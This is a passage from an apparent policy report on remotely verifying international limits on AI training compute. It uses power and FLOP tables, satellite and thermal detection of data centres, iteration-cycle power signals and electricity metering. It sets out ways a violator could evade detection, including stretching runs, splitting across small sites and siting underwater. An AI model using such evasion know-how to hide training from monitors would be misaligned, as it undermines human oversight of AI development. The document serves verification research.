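| 10²³ FLOP | 100 | 33 days | 0.13 MW | 0.1 GWh | 0.09 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,000 | 33 days | 1.3 MW | 1 GWh | 0.9 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 | 33 days | 13 MW | 10 GWh | 9 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 100,000 | 33 days | 130 MW | 103 GWh | 90 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,000,000 | 33 days | 1,300 MW | 1,030 GWh | 890 |

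Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, and Teague and colleagues cite data covering 54 days of that training. By the same formula, those 54 days used about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 21 megawatts. That would exceed the 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ limits but be legal, with a licence, under the two proposals that allow 10²⁷.

The violator need not take 33 days, since 100 H100s could finish the 10²⁴ run in about eleven months at 0.13 megawatts, and 10,000 could do it in just over three days at 13 megawatts. A limit in FLOP more or less fixes how much electricity a run uses on a given type of chip, but the power depends on how many chips run at once. Most remote sensors respond to power or to the size of the building, neither of which adds up over time the way FLOP does.

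This is the practical reason for limits on computing capacity. A cap of 10²⁰ FLOP per second corresponds to about 100,000 H100s at peak speed, drawing 130 megawatts, and a cap of 10¹⁹ to a tenth of that. Someone with 10,000 H100s, under the lower cap, would need about nine years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Sixteen H100s draw 21 kilowatts, about as much as one electric car on a street charger.

The assumptions also make the run easier to detect. H100s can perform twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the MIRI draft counts the 8-bit operations in full. In the draft's own calculation, Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and 50 per cent of peak speed, which they call "realistic but optimistic". Sixteen H100s then reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years, compared with 21 days and nearly six years at 16 bits and 35 per cent. On their figures, about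 350 chips could complete the prohibited run in 33 days with less than half a megawatt, so a cautious designer of a monitoring system would plan for that instead of 1.3 megawatts.

Suppose a monitor somehow knew that a site had drawn 13 megawatts for 33 days and used it all for one training run on H100s. Depending on the power per chip (1 to 1.5 kilowatts), the numerical precision and the share of peak speed, the run could have been anywhere from 0.9 × 10²⁵ to 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is a fourfold range, about the same as the error an analyst would have made by applying the Nevada formula to a Soviet test in Kazakhstan. The superpowers corrected that error by cooperating over their test sites. Here the monitor would need the operator to reveal the type of chip and how efficiently it was running.

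Most research on verifying AI agreements deals with larger runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only uses of thousands of chips for multiple months. For example, 3,000 H100s running for three months would perform about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times the MIRI limit and about eighty times its limit for existing models. A method that works at that scale may not work for the smallest violations that the draft treaty defines.

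### The same energy, released slowly

Judged by energy alone, a training run looks detectable from a distance. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP uses the energy equivalent of 0.9 kilotons of TNT, almost as much as a 1-kiloton nuclear test releases, and the planned seismic network can detect a test of that size anywhere in the world. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses about 90 kilotons, six times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

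But the larger run releases its energy over 33 days. At 130 megawatts it uses a kiloton's worth of energy every nine hours, while the nuclear device releases its kiloton in about a millionth of a second. The device's power is therefore about 4 × 10¹⁸ watts, some 32 billion times that of the data centre. Rock can't move out of the way in a microsecond, so the explosion creates a shock wave, whereas the air around a data centre can carry the energy off gradually.

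The energy also leaves as low-grade heat, which has few uses. Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip turns into heat, which the cooling system releases to the air or to water at a few tens of degrees above the surroundings. This heat produces no seismic or pressure wave, and wind and mixing dilute it. Strong midday sunshine delivers about a kilowatt to every square metre of ground, so 130 megawatts is about as much power as the sun delivers to 13 hectares, or about 18 football pitches.

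A monitor trying to find a data centre from a distance has to rely on what the centre takes in and gives off in normal operation, because it produces nothing comparable to the seismic waves of an underground nuclear test.

### What enters and leaves the site

The chips need **electricity**, which may come from the public grid or from generators on the site. The load is high and nearly constant day and night, but some factories, hospitals and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads.

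A site gives off heat at almost exactly the rate it draws electricity, and the cooling equipment it needs changes with its size. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents as needing large water-cooled chillers or rows of cooling towers, which are normally economic only above 5 to 10 megawatts and look out of place on a small building. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the operator can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. At 100, the installation fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. The physical signs therefore get weaker as the run gets smaller, and eventually the cooling equipment is the same as that used on ordinary buildings.

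The **iteration cycle** is a regular rise and fall in a training cluster's power draw, about once a second. The chips draw close to their full power while they work through their shares of a batch. Their power drops when they exchange results over the network, because their arithmetic units are mostly idle. No chip can start on the next batch until the combined result has arrived, so power rises and falls across the whole cluster together, at a pace set by the slowest chip.

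Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) modelled this cycle mathematically in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. In their model, a run completes 0.5 to 1.5 cycles a second and spends 55 to 80 per cent of each cycle computing, after which power falls by about 30 per cent of the run's peak. With their figure of 850 watts per chip, 100,000 chips in step would swing by about 25 megawatts. These numbers come from a simulation whose parameters they took largely from an earlier study of how AI loads affect power grid stability. They had no measurements from a real large cluster.

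The power swing is so large because the chips act together. If 100 machines each fluctuate by a kilowatt at the same moments, the total fluctuates by 100 kilowatts. If they fluctuate independently, their fluctuations partly cancel, and the total typically varies by only about 10 kilowatts, because independent variation grows with the square root of the number of machines. Requests from users arrive at random, so inference on many separate servers behaves more like the independent machines.

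The cycle isn't perfectly regular. An overheating chip or a congested network link can slow the whole run by tens of per cent for anything from tens of seconds to hours. Hardware also fails. Meta's run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. The cycle indicates only that many chips are working in step, so Kimpson and colleagues warn that other loads with a similar rhythm could set off a detector built to find it.

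The chips have to reach the site before the run can begin. They emit nothing in transit that a distant sensor could detect, but they are specialised goods from a small number of manufacturers, and each sale leaves some paperwork. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month needs hundreds of them, even under assumptions that favour the violator.

**Construction** is the most visible stage for a large site because it involves clearing ground, connecting power and installing cooling plant. It also happens well before the run, which gives a monitor time to react. Seismic stations, by contrast, record a nuclear test only after the tester has obtained the results. An operator who puts a few hundred chips into an existing building does little construction for a monitor to detect.

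Network traffic is heaviest between the chips, and in an ordinary run that traffic never leaves the building. Once the training data are inside, little has to cross the site boundary unless the operator divides the run between several sites.

The entries below are judgements of how far these meet the six conditions that make remote monitoring of nuclear tests possible. Several depend on the size of the site.

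| | Large, sudden release of energy | Hard to suppress | Travels far by itself | Known background | Marker that nothing innocent has | Sensors possible without the suspect's consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Large but slow | Yes, though the source can be private | Only along power lines | Known to the local utility, rarely to foreigners | No, factories draw steady loads too | Rarely |
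| Heat | Large but slow | Yes | No, it soon disperses, though infrared light from warm surfaces reaches space | Partly | No | Yes, from orbit |
| Iteration cycle | No, a swing of megawatts at large sites | Partly, at a cost | Only along power lines | Poorly, with few public measurements | Partly | Rarely, it needs a meter near the site |
| Chips | No | Yes, a run can't do without them | No, but records of sales can | Partly, from production and sales figures | No, inference uses the same chips | Partly, if producing countries cooperate |
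| Construction | No | At large sites | Yes, it is visible from above | Well for large data centres, badly for small ones | No, it looks like any data centre | Yes, from orbit |
| Network traffic | No | Only if one site does all the work | Only along cables | Poorly | Partly, if several sites train together | Rarely |

No row has a "yes" in the first column. All the markers are weak because a prohibited run uses the same machines in the same kind of building as a legal one. The best "yes" entries are in different rows. The iteration cycle comes closest to showing that a site is training a model, but its signal stays in the wiring. Construction is visible from orbit but gives very little indication of what the chips will do.

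### Why the target keeps shrinking

A table that converts FLOP into megawatts goes out of date within a year or two, and the error always favours the violator, because newer chips use less power for the same computation. Seismic estimates of nuclear yield don't have this problem, since the rock under the former Soviet test site in eastern Kazakhstan carries seismic waves as well as it did in 1974.

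Newer chips do more work for each unit of electricity, so a training run at a given FLOP limit needs a smaller site. Teague and colleagues allow about 150 megawatts for a cluster of 100,000 H100s, and up to 200 megawatts with denser hardware such as Nvidia's B200. A B200 performs roughly two and a half times as many operations a second as an H100, so the work done per watt nearly doubles. At these rates, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 33 days needs 400 B200s and 0.8 megawatts, compared with 1,000 chips and 1.5 megawatts for H100s.

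Better algorithms matter more because they weaken the limit itself. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. MIRI has since written that newer data show a much faster decline, without giving a figure. At the slower rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ in four years. If the developer keeps to H100s and a 33-day schedule, the load falls from 130 megawatts, which requires a dedicated substation, to 43 after one year, 14 after two and 5 after three. After four years it is 1.6 megawatts, less than many hospitals draw.

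The computation needed doesn't fall smoothly either. By the same 2024 estimate, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut it about sevenfold in one step, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A steady decline gives governments warning, but after a jump like that they might not learn that their limit was too high until someone had already trained a model they meant to prohibit.

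Several proposals therefore include ways to change the limit. In the MIRI draft, the head of the treaty's technical body can change it immediately for thirty days in an emergency, after which the United States and China have to agree. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest an expert panel that would lower the limit whenever a model matched earlier results on a broad set of tests using less computation. They admit that the science of such tests is immature and that the limit would need a wide safety margin.

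MIRI's other remedy is to slow the decline by banning research into more efficient training, which it concedes is controversial and normally a bad idea. In the long run, whether monitoring works may depend more on that ban than on any sensor. Scher and colleagues argue that without it, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough to train dangerous models. They think it is unclear whether anyone could monitor those computers, and that doing so would be morally undesirable anyway. In a comment on MIRI's explanation of its limits, one reader thought it possible that 10²⁰ FLOP is already enough for a superhuman system. A single H100 could do that much computation in 27 hours, and no inspector could realistically detect it. The reader concluded that an agreement should not depend on enforcing such a limit.

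A violator could also split a large run across several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Twenty such sites using H100s could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in 33 days. They would use the same total energy as a single large site, but each would draw 6.5 megawatts instead of 130.

Splitting a run across sites is difficult because the sites have to exchange results over links far slower than those inside a building. If a model has a trillion parameters and the adjustment to each takes up two bytes, sending one full set would take almost eleven minutes over a link of 25 gigabits a second, the speed above which the MIRI draft treats separate groups of chips as one cluster. Inside a data centre, the chips finish a whole training cycle in about a second. Developers therefore have to compress the results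 or exchange them less often, and methods for doing both are improving.

The exchange also creates a new signal, because sites that train together have to keep sending each other large amounts of data. Inference needs much less, because text is very small compared with a full set of adjustments. Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference by physically limiting the connections between groups of chips so that they can't join a larger run, though an inspector would first have to know where the chips were.

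Partly for this reason, they would track chips from the factory rather than rely on finding secret data centres. Twenty small sites are harder to find than one big one, but together they need just as many chips, and the chips come through a narrow supply chain. This argument is strongest for chips not yet made. A search for chips already sold has to start with what the buildings that house them look like.

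## Searching from orbit for buildings, cooling plant and heat

A satellite cannot photograph chips under a roof, but a large AI data centre keeps much of its equipment outdoors. Operators now pack chips so densely that the cooling equipment no longer fits inside and stands on the roof or in rows along the walls instead. Anyone who buys a sharp enough image can count the cooling units.

*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), by the research institute Epoch AI, presents a public database of large AI data centres, which the institute's analysts compile from satellite images, permits and company statements. The database is the best public test so far of how much outsiders can learn about such sites without the owners' permission, but it is an easy test because the owners usually announce their sites.

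### From a news story to a number of chips

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the search begins with company announcements, newspapers, commercial databases and social media. The New York Times, for example, alerted the analysts to Amazon data centres in Mississippi. They had read that some were in Madison County, so they looked through images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and found that the buildings there matched an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana. The analysts sometimes find one site while looking for another. They came across Amazon and Microsoft data centres while looking for part of a Meta project in an Ohio business park.

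From above, a data centre can look like a warehouse or a factory, so the analysts look for three features together: cooling units with fans on top, a row of box-shaped backup generators beside the building, and a substation, which lowers the voltage of the power from the grid. American substations are usually outdoors, on grey slabs covered with equipment and cables, but Chinese ones are often inside a building, so an analyst trained on American sites could miss them.

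Once the analysts know the exact location, they track it over time. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, with pixels 10 metres across, are sharp enough to show when the land was cleared and the roofs were finished. Counting cooling fans requires commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less. Permits often list the number of planned buildings and sometimes the type of cooling.

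The next step is to estimate power from the cooling equipment. The analysts collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. Then they calculate:

IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that the computers and network equipment use. The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling plant also has to remove. To get the whole site's peak power, the analysts usually multiply IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, whose buildings waste little electricity, and by 1.4 for others.

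One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. The industry allows 3 gallons a minute for each "ton" of cooling, and a cooling-tower ton is 4,396 watts. The permitted flow therefore corresponds to 48,160 tons, or 212 megawatts, which is within 1 per cent of the model's figure.

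To convert power into computing capacity, the analysts need to know the type of chip. If nobody has disclosed it, they infer it from the owner and the opening date, assuming chips go into service one quarter after they are sold. They then divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of server and network power, and convert the result into H100-equivalents.

A site's computing capacity depends heavily on the type of chip it uses, as well as on its power. In late November 2026 Epoch AI listed Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 megawatts of IT power and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, at 824 megawatts. Yet Abilene had more computing capacity, with about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents to New Carlisle's 818,000, because Amazon mostly installs chips of its own design. Satellites cannot see the chips at either site.

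Forecasts depend even more on the chips. Epoch AI estimates 237 megawatts and 199,000 H100-equivalents for the first three buildings at one site. It expects a fourth in January 2028, because the owner has cleared enough land for one. That building would add only 79 megawatts but 304,000 H100-equivalents, more than the first three combined, presumably because Epoch AI expects it to hold much newer chips.

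### How far to trust the estimates

Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be twice or half what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it, but the errors found in practice are smaller. The model was almost exact in the two cases where Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, such as an estimate from the number of chips, the model's results were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. These results overstate the model's accuracy, because the analysts had adjusted it to fit the same reference data after finding larger errors. More generally, they estimate that four out of five IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so a site estimated at 100 megawatts would usually be between 71 and 140 megawatts.

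Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another causes worse errors. The analysts first took the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside, although one can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power. Until then, a monitor who relied on counting fans couldn't estimate the power use of a building that could hold a very large training run.

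For important sites the analysts therefore compare several kinds of evidence. They have six estimates of the power of each building at Abilene, some from company reports and others from the cooling and chip models. These range from 139 to 190 megawatts, and the analysts settled on 147. Even a perfect estimate would give only the most power a site can use, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80 per cent of that because of idle time and maintenance.

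When the database opened in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites with about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. A year later it covered 96, with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power and 19.6 gigawatts in total. New York City's peak demand is about 11 gigawatts. The analysts estimated that on 6 November 2026 the database covered 45 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity (90 per cent confidence interval: 30 to 78 per cent). The world total comes from a separate estimate of chip sales.

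The 45 per cent figure depends partly on which sites the analysts chose to cover, so it isn't the probability of finding a data centre. They mostly choose the largest sites, most of them in the United States, and generally leave out any that opened before 2024. Much of the missing capacity is at sites they haven't tried to cover, including many under 100 megawatts. But a news story or a permit usually led them to the sites they did find, and an undeclared site would be much less likely to have either. The database is good evidence that analysts can measure a large site once they know where it is, but weaker evidence that they could find one its owner wanted to keep secret.

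### Checking announcements against images

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests ordinary satellite photography on two known sites. The federation, an American research organisation, has long studied nuclear facilities from above. The study's author, a trained imagery analyst, had also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the two projects are not fully independent.

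The first site is a data centre that the company Khazna is building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with 20 planned halls of 5 megawatts each. An image from May 2024 shows two construction yards and some storage units, but an analyst could not have told from it what would be built. Khazna announced the project on 15 October 2024, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows that work had started.

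In April 2025 Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the metal frame was only nearing completion in August. The author allows that Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase. Khazna had also promised to have the site running by the third quarter of 2025, but later moved the first phase to December 2026, a date the images make more believable. In this case, an outsider using free images could tell that a public statement was several months premature.

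The second site is Colossus, the computing centre of Elon Musk's company xAI in Memphis, Tennessee, which has about 200,000 chips. The local utility had published the capacity of one substation as 150 megawatts. The author saw another of about the same size in an image and inferred that it could also supply 150 megawatts, which the utility's announcements confirmed. The estimate from the cooling equipment was much less precise, roughly 200 to 500 megawatts for a site with a published capacity of 300. Colossus uses both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, so an analyst has to identify both kinds correctly.

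The federation concludes that satellite photographs are better for following construction than for watching a finished site, where little changes except the cars in the car park. It also says they are poorly suited to finding unknown data centres, because the buildings may be too generic and the equipment varies between companies and countries. This conclusion matters more for a treaty than the two case studies do.

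Cost is one obstacle to searching a whole country. Commercial images start at around 15 dollars per square kilometre, so a single pass over China's 9.6 million square kilometres would cost about 144 million dollars. Images sharp enough to count cooling fans cost more. Governments with their own satellites don't have to buy images, but they still have to inspect them. A cheaper search would use free images to rule out farmland and mountains, and buy sharp ones only for industrial areas. That would work for new sites on open land, but it would do little to find chips in an existing building.

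### Why size decides

The smaller a data centre is, the more its cooling equipment resembles that of ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten used statistics on American commercial buildings to show how common each kind of equipment is.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Likely cooling equipment | Where else it is found in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, against 3% of smaller ones |
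| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers are on 3% of buildings, which have 19% of the floor space |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Two to six ordinary air-conditioning units | Packaged units are on 43% of buildings, which have 58% of the floor space |

Ten thousand chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, roughly the size of a supermarket. A row of cooling towers would be unusual at a building that size.

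The 3 per cent in the first row amounts to well over 100,000 smaller buildings with a cooling tower, because the United States has nearly six million commercial buildings. A monitor would have to distinguish data centres from these by the size of the towers relative to the building, which the survey doesn't cover. The monitor would also need similar statistics for other countries, since air conditioning is rarer in some and building styles differ.

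In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built an image classifier, a program that sorts satellite pictures into data centres and other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed four smaller ones, of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists described automatic detection as mostly conceptual, so a working classifier is an advance.

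But the result doesn't establish a threshold of 10 megawatts. The sample included only four facilities below that size, all of which the classifier missed. The largest was 3.2 megawatts, so the classifier wasn't tested on sites between 3.2 and 10. It found every large site in the sample, but it might miss others. If it had found 20 out of 20, for example, its true success rate could still be as low as 86 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

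Koopmanschap and Barten also give no false-alarm rate, which a monitor would need just as much. A program that wrongly flagged one in a thousand American commercial buildings would produce nearly 6,000 false alarms. Even a program that made no mistakes would flag every legitimate data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably too low. An analyst could feasibly check that many sites against a list of declared ones and look closely only at those not on it.

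Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure depends on this one study, and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. If the owner is trying to hide it, they think monitors can't rule out undeclared sites even as large as 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the upper end would be hard to hide.

A 33-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s draws 13 megawatts, which is in the range where the classifier succeeded. A violator could spread the same run over 330 days, which would reduce its power to 1.3 megawatts, in the range where the classifier failed. A 33-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP would also draw 1.3 megawatts.

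### What thermal cameras add

Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and a warmer surface gives off more. Satellites measure this radiation with thermal infrared sensors, and software corrects for the atmosphere and calculates the surface temperature. Satellites routinely find wildfires this way, as *Wildfire Propagation Modeling using Satellite-Derived Parameters and Generalized Elliptical Frames* (2025) describes. Fires are easy to detect because radiation grows with the fourth power of absolute temperature. Burning ground at 800 °C gives off about 75 kilowatts per square metre, over 160 times as much as a roof at 27 °C. Cooling equipment is usually only a few tens of degrees warmer than its surroundings.

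Pixel size determines how much a small object's heat is averaged with that of its surroundings. Thermal pixels are 1 kilometre across for MODIS, an instrument on NASA's Terra satellite, 100 metres for the Landsat satellites, and 3.5 metres for HotSat-2, a commercial satellite that the British company SatVu launched on 30 March 2026. The table compares all the heat from a 13-megawatt site and a 1.3-megawatt site with midday sunlight, which is about 1,000 watts per square metre. For the smallest pixels, it assumes that the sites cover 2,000 and 200 square metres respectively.

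| Pixel size | 13 MW site | 1.3 MW site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 13 W/m², 1.3% of sunlight | 1.3 W/m², 0.13% of sunlight |
| 100 m | 1,300 W/m², 130% of sunlight | 130 W/m², 13% of sunlight |
| 3.5 m | 6,500 W/m² in about 160 pixels | 6,500 W/m² in about 16 pixels |

At 100 metres the larger site appears to give off more heat than the midday sun delivers, but very little of that heat reaches the satellite as radiation. Fans blow most of it away as warm air, and cooling towers release most of theirs as water vapour. Satellites measure surface temperatures, not air temperatures (NASA LCLUC, *Land cover modulates the relationship between ECOSTRESS land surface temperature and urban*, 2026).

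As a rough estimate, if the cooling equipment of the 13-megawatt site has a surface of 500 square metres and is 20 °C warmer than its surroundings, it radiates about 135 watts per square metre more than they do. That is 68 kilowatts in all, or half a per cent of the site's heat. Averaged over a Landsat pixel, this makes the surface look about 1.1 °C warmer. For the 1.3-megawatt site, with a tenth of the equipment, the difference is about 0.1 °C. Dark and pale roofs in the same street can easily differ by 20 °C on a sunny day, so neither site would stand out in a single Landsat image.

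An analyst who knows the site can compare it with its own past. The journalism project Amenaza Roboto did this for a data centre in Uruguay with a maximum capacity of 12 megawatts, close to the larger example. Using 25 years of Landsat data, it found that the site stays warmer than the area around it, according to the Pulitzer Center. That is the most relevant published measurement for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but it isn't clear how much of the warming comes from the computers, because replacing grass with roofs and asphalt also warms the ground.

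The same doubt applies to a much larger study from 2026. A team led by Andrea Marinoni at the University of Cambridge compared NASA temperature data for more than 6,000 data centres and found that the land around them had warmed by an average of 2 °C and by as much as 9 °C. Fortune (2026) reported that the effect extended up to 10 kilometres. The paper has not been peer-reviewed and, according to Bisnow, a property news service, has met with some scepticism. The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, notes that the study attributes the warming to waste heat only implicitly.

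A simple calculation supports the sceptics on warming far from a data centre. If all the heat from a 100-megawatt data centre were spread over a circle 10 kilometres in radius, it would come to 0.3 watts per square metre, enough to warm the surface by about 0.05 °C. If the measured warming extends that far, most of it must have another cause, such as the growth of the surrounding town.

Small pixels avoid much of this problem. At 3.5 metres, the cooling equipment of the larger site would fill about 40 pixels and that of the smaller one about four, and each would show the full 20 °C. SatVu's marketing article *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that the company's images can show when a data centre starts operating, often days or weeks before the owner announces it, and which of its substation units are carrying a load. SatVu published these claims about eleven weeks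 before it launched HotSat-2. It illustrates them with a picture of a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, which shows how little heat reveals about the type of computation.

A drone flight gives a more concrete example, though it too comes from a firm selling its services. SynMax's *From land clearing to thermal signatures* describes a 50-megawatt building in Vineland that was due to start up in October 2025. The cooling units were all in place on the roof, but the drone's thermal images showed them uniformly cold, so SynMax concluded that the building was not yet running. An ordinary photograph would have shown only the finished equipment. However, drones need access to the airspace above the site, which a state with something to hide can refuse.

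SatVu also says its monitoring works "regardless of weather", which is hard to reconcile with the physics. Clouds absorb infrared radiation from the ground and emit their own, so the satellite measures the temperature of the cloud tops (Alfouly, 2026, *Fast Fourier Convolutional GAN for 30 m Clear-Sky Land Surface Temperature Gap-Free*). Errors from thin clouds are harder to spot, because thin clouds let part of the signal through and make the ground look cooler than it is.

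The two current Landsat satellites together pass over a given place about every eight days, so roughly four times during a 33-day run. If each pass had a 50 per cent chance of clear sky, the chance of at least one usable image would be 94 per cent. In a region where only one pass in five is clear, it would be 59 per cent. Season also matters. *The use of spectral indices in environmental monitoring of smouldering coal-waste dumps* (2026) found that a smouldering dump in Poland was easiest to see in January and February, when its surroundings were coldest.

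High-resolution thermal images are useful for checking a site that another method has already found, but of little use for searching a country, even in good weather. One SatVu scene covers 16 square kilometres, so imaging all of China would take 600,000 scenes.

### Data centres under water

Cooling with seawater would remove the fans and towers that analysts look for. Teague and colleagues studied whether a state could run 100,000 H100s in sealed steel capsules on the seabed, supplied by a cable from the shore, and whether anyone would notice. The cluster would need 150 to 200 megawatts, and nobody has built anything close to this. Microsoft operated a 240-kilowatt capsule with 864 servers off Orkney from 2018 to 2020 and dropped the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander runs commercial modules off Hainan and a partly submerged facility near Shanghai that was drawing 2.3 megawatts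 in May 2026.

How much this would warm the sea depends on how quickly new water flows past:

temperature rise = heat released each second ÷ (heat capacity of a cubic metre of water × cubic metres flowing past each second)

Teague and colleagues estimated the warming from 150 megawatts of heat released into almost still water 35 metres deep. The water would warm by about 0.7 °C if the heat mixed through the full depth, and by 2.4 °C in summer, when only the top 10 metres mix. Sea-surface temperatures vary naturally by 0.3 to 0.5 °C even in quieter ocean basins, so a satellite might detect the site in a lake or a sheltered bay. Ordinary coastal currents would usually keep the warming below the natural variation. Satellites have tracked warm water from a nuclear power station in South Korea for up to 100 kilometres, but that plant has a capacity of about 5,900 megawatts and releases its water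 at the surface.

Sound would help to detect underwater data centres only at close range. Electrical transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the mains supply, and Teague and colleagues estimate that a floating listening device would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres. That is inside the 22 kilometres of territorial sea that a coastal state controls. Offshore wind farms and ships make the same hum. The test-ban network's hydrophones would help little, because they depend on the deep sound channel and existing underwater data centres are in shallow coastal water.

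The work of building the site would be much easier to detect. Only 14 to 17 countries can design and build full-sized submarines, which takes the same skill in making pressure-resistant hulls. Their shipyards are large and well known. About 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables needed. Ships broadcast their identity and position by radio, and radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, can spot a ship that has switched its transmitter off. Large training clusters need constant maintenance, so ships would return repeatedly for repairs. But this monitoring would miss a cable laid before an agreement came into force.

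Teague and colleagues conclude that underwater sites are possible but less likely than underground ones or ones disguised as ordinary industrial buildings on land. They reason mainly from cost, arguing that a state would accept the expense and delays of working under water only if secrecy mattered more to it than performance. On land, maintenance is easier and construction attracts less attention. The sites they consider more likely are also hard to identify in satellite images, so their conclusion offers limited reassurance.

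### What an image cannot show

Images taken during construction give the best view of the inside. Before the roof goes on, the foundations may show how the builders plan to arrange the rows of racks, which gives another estimate of capacity. Afterwards an analyst can see cooling equipment, power connections and perhaps heat, which is enough to challenge a false declaration if the site isn't on the list or has far more cooling than its stated power requires. The International Atomic Energy Agency already has a team that analyses satellite images for nuclear inspections, as the Federation of American Scientists notes, and its inspectors can visit declared facilities to follow up.

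This evidence isn't enough to verify a limit on training. Epoch AI's definition of an AI data centre covers sites used for experiments, for training or for running finished models. Its analysts often can't even establish which company is using a site, because AI developers' contracts for renting computing capacity tend to be secret.

Epoch AI estimates the size of each building at Abilene at 147 megawatts, enough for about 113,000 H100s at 1.3 kilowatts each. At 35 per cent of their peak speed, those chips could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. The building would need the same cooling towers and substation if the chips spent those 29 days answering users' questions instead.

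## Reading electricity use from outside the site

The electricity supplied to the Abilene building reveals more about the work inside than its roof does, because chips draw current differently when they are training a model, running one to answer questions, or idle. An outsider who could measure the current would learn how large the load is, how it changes over a day, and whether it swings from one second to the next. Utilities and grid operators already measure much of this for their own purposes, so the instruments are less of an obstacle than who owns the readings and how far from the meters the signal can still be detected.

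### The size of the load

Utilities meter each large customer for billing, usually to within about one per cent, while most of Epoch AI's satellite estimates are accurate only to within a factor of 1.4. A meter also records total energy over time, just as a training limit applies to total FLOP, so a run spread over enough time that Clymer's image classifier would miss it still comes to the same total on the electricity bill.

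Total electricity use is better evidence that a site stayed under a computing limit than that it exceeded one. A site that draws 13 megawatts for 33 days can perform at most about 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s, or roughly 7 × 10²⁵ on the more efficient B200s. If the limit were 10²⁶, the meter reading alone would rule out a breach in those 33 days, but with a limit of 10²⁵ it would show only that a breach was possible, since the chips might not have been used for training. Wasil and colleagues expect coarse energy readings to reveal only large violations, and they call for more research on converting energy into FLOP.

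An electrical load is easier to spot when fewer others look like it. The table uses a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite, and their rule of about 1 kilowatt per H100.

| Steady load | H100s | Data centres worldwide at least this large (2023) | Other customers with similar loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10,000 | 335 to 1,325 | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip plants, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and campuses |
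| 1 MW | 1,000 | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores, telephone exchanges |
| 0.1 MW | 100 | 10,000 to 30,000 | Mid-size commercial customers, millions of them in the United States |

Pilz and Heim had only 70 per cent confidence in the 10-megawatt range, and they lacked data on many company-owned and Chinese sites. Their estimate also dates from 2023. National Law Review's *Turbines at the Fence Line* (2026) reports nearly 4,000 data-centre projects under construction worldwide. If only a quarter of them exceed 10 megawatts, the total is now at least three-quarters higher than Pilz and Heim's estimate.

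Cryptocurrency mines are the closest match to AI training sites, because they too are buildings full of chips that run day and night. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 of them, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. They average 75 megawatts each, and the largest reach 500.

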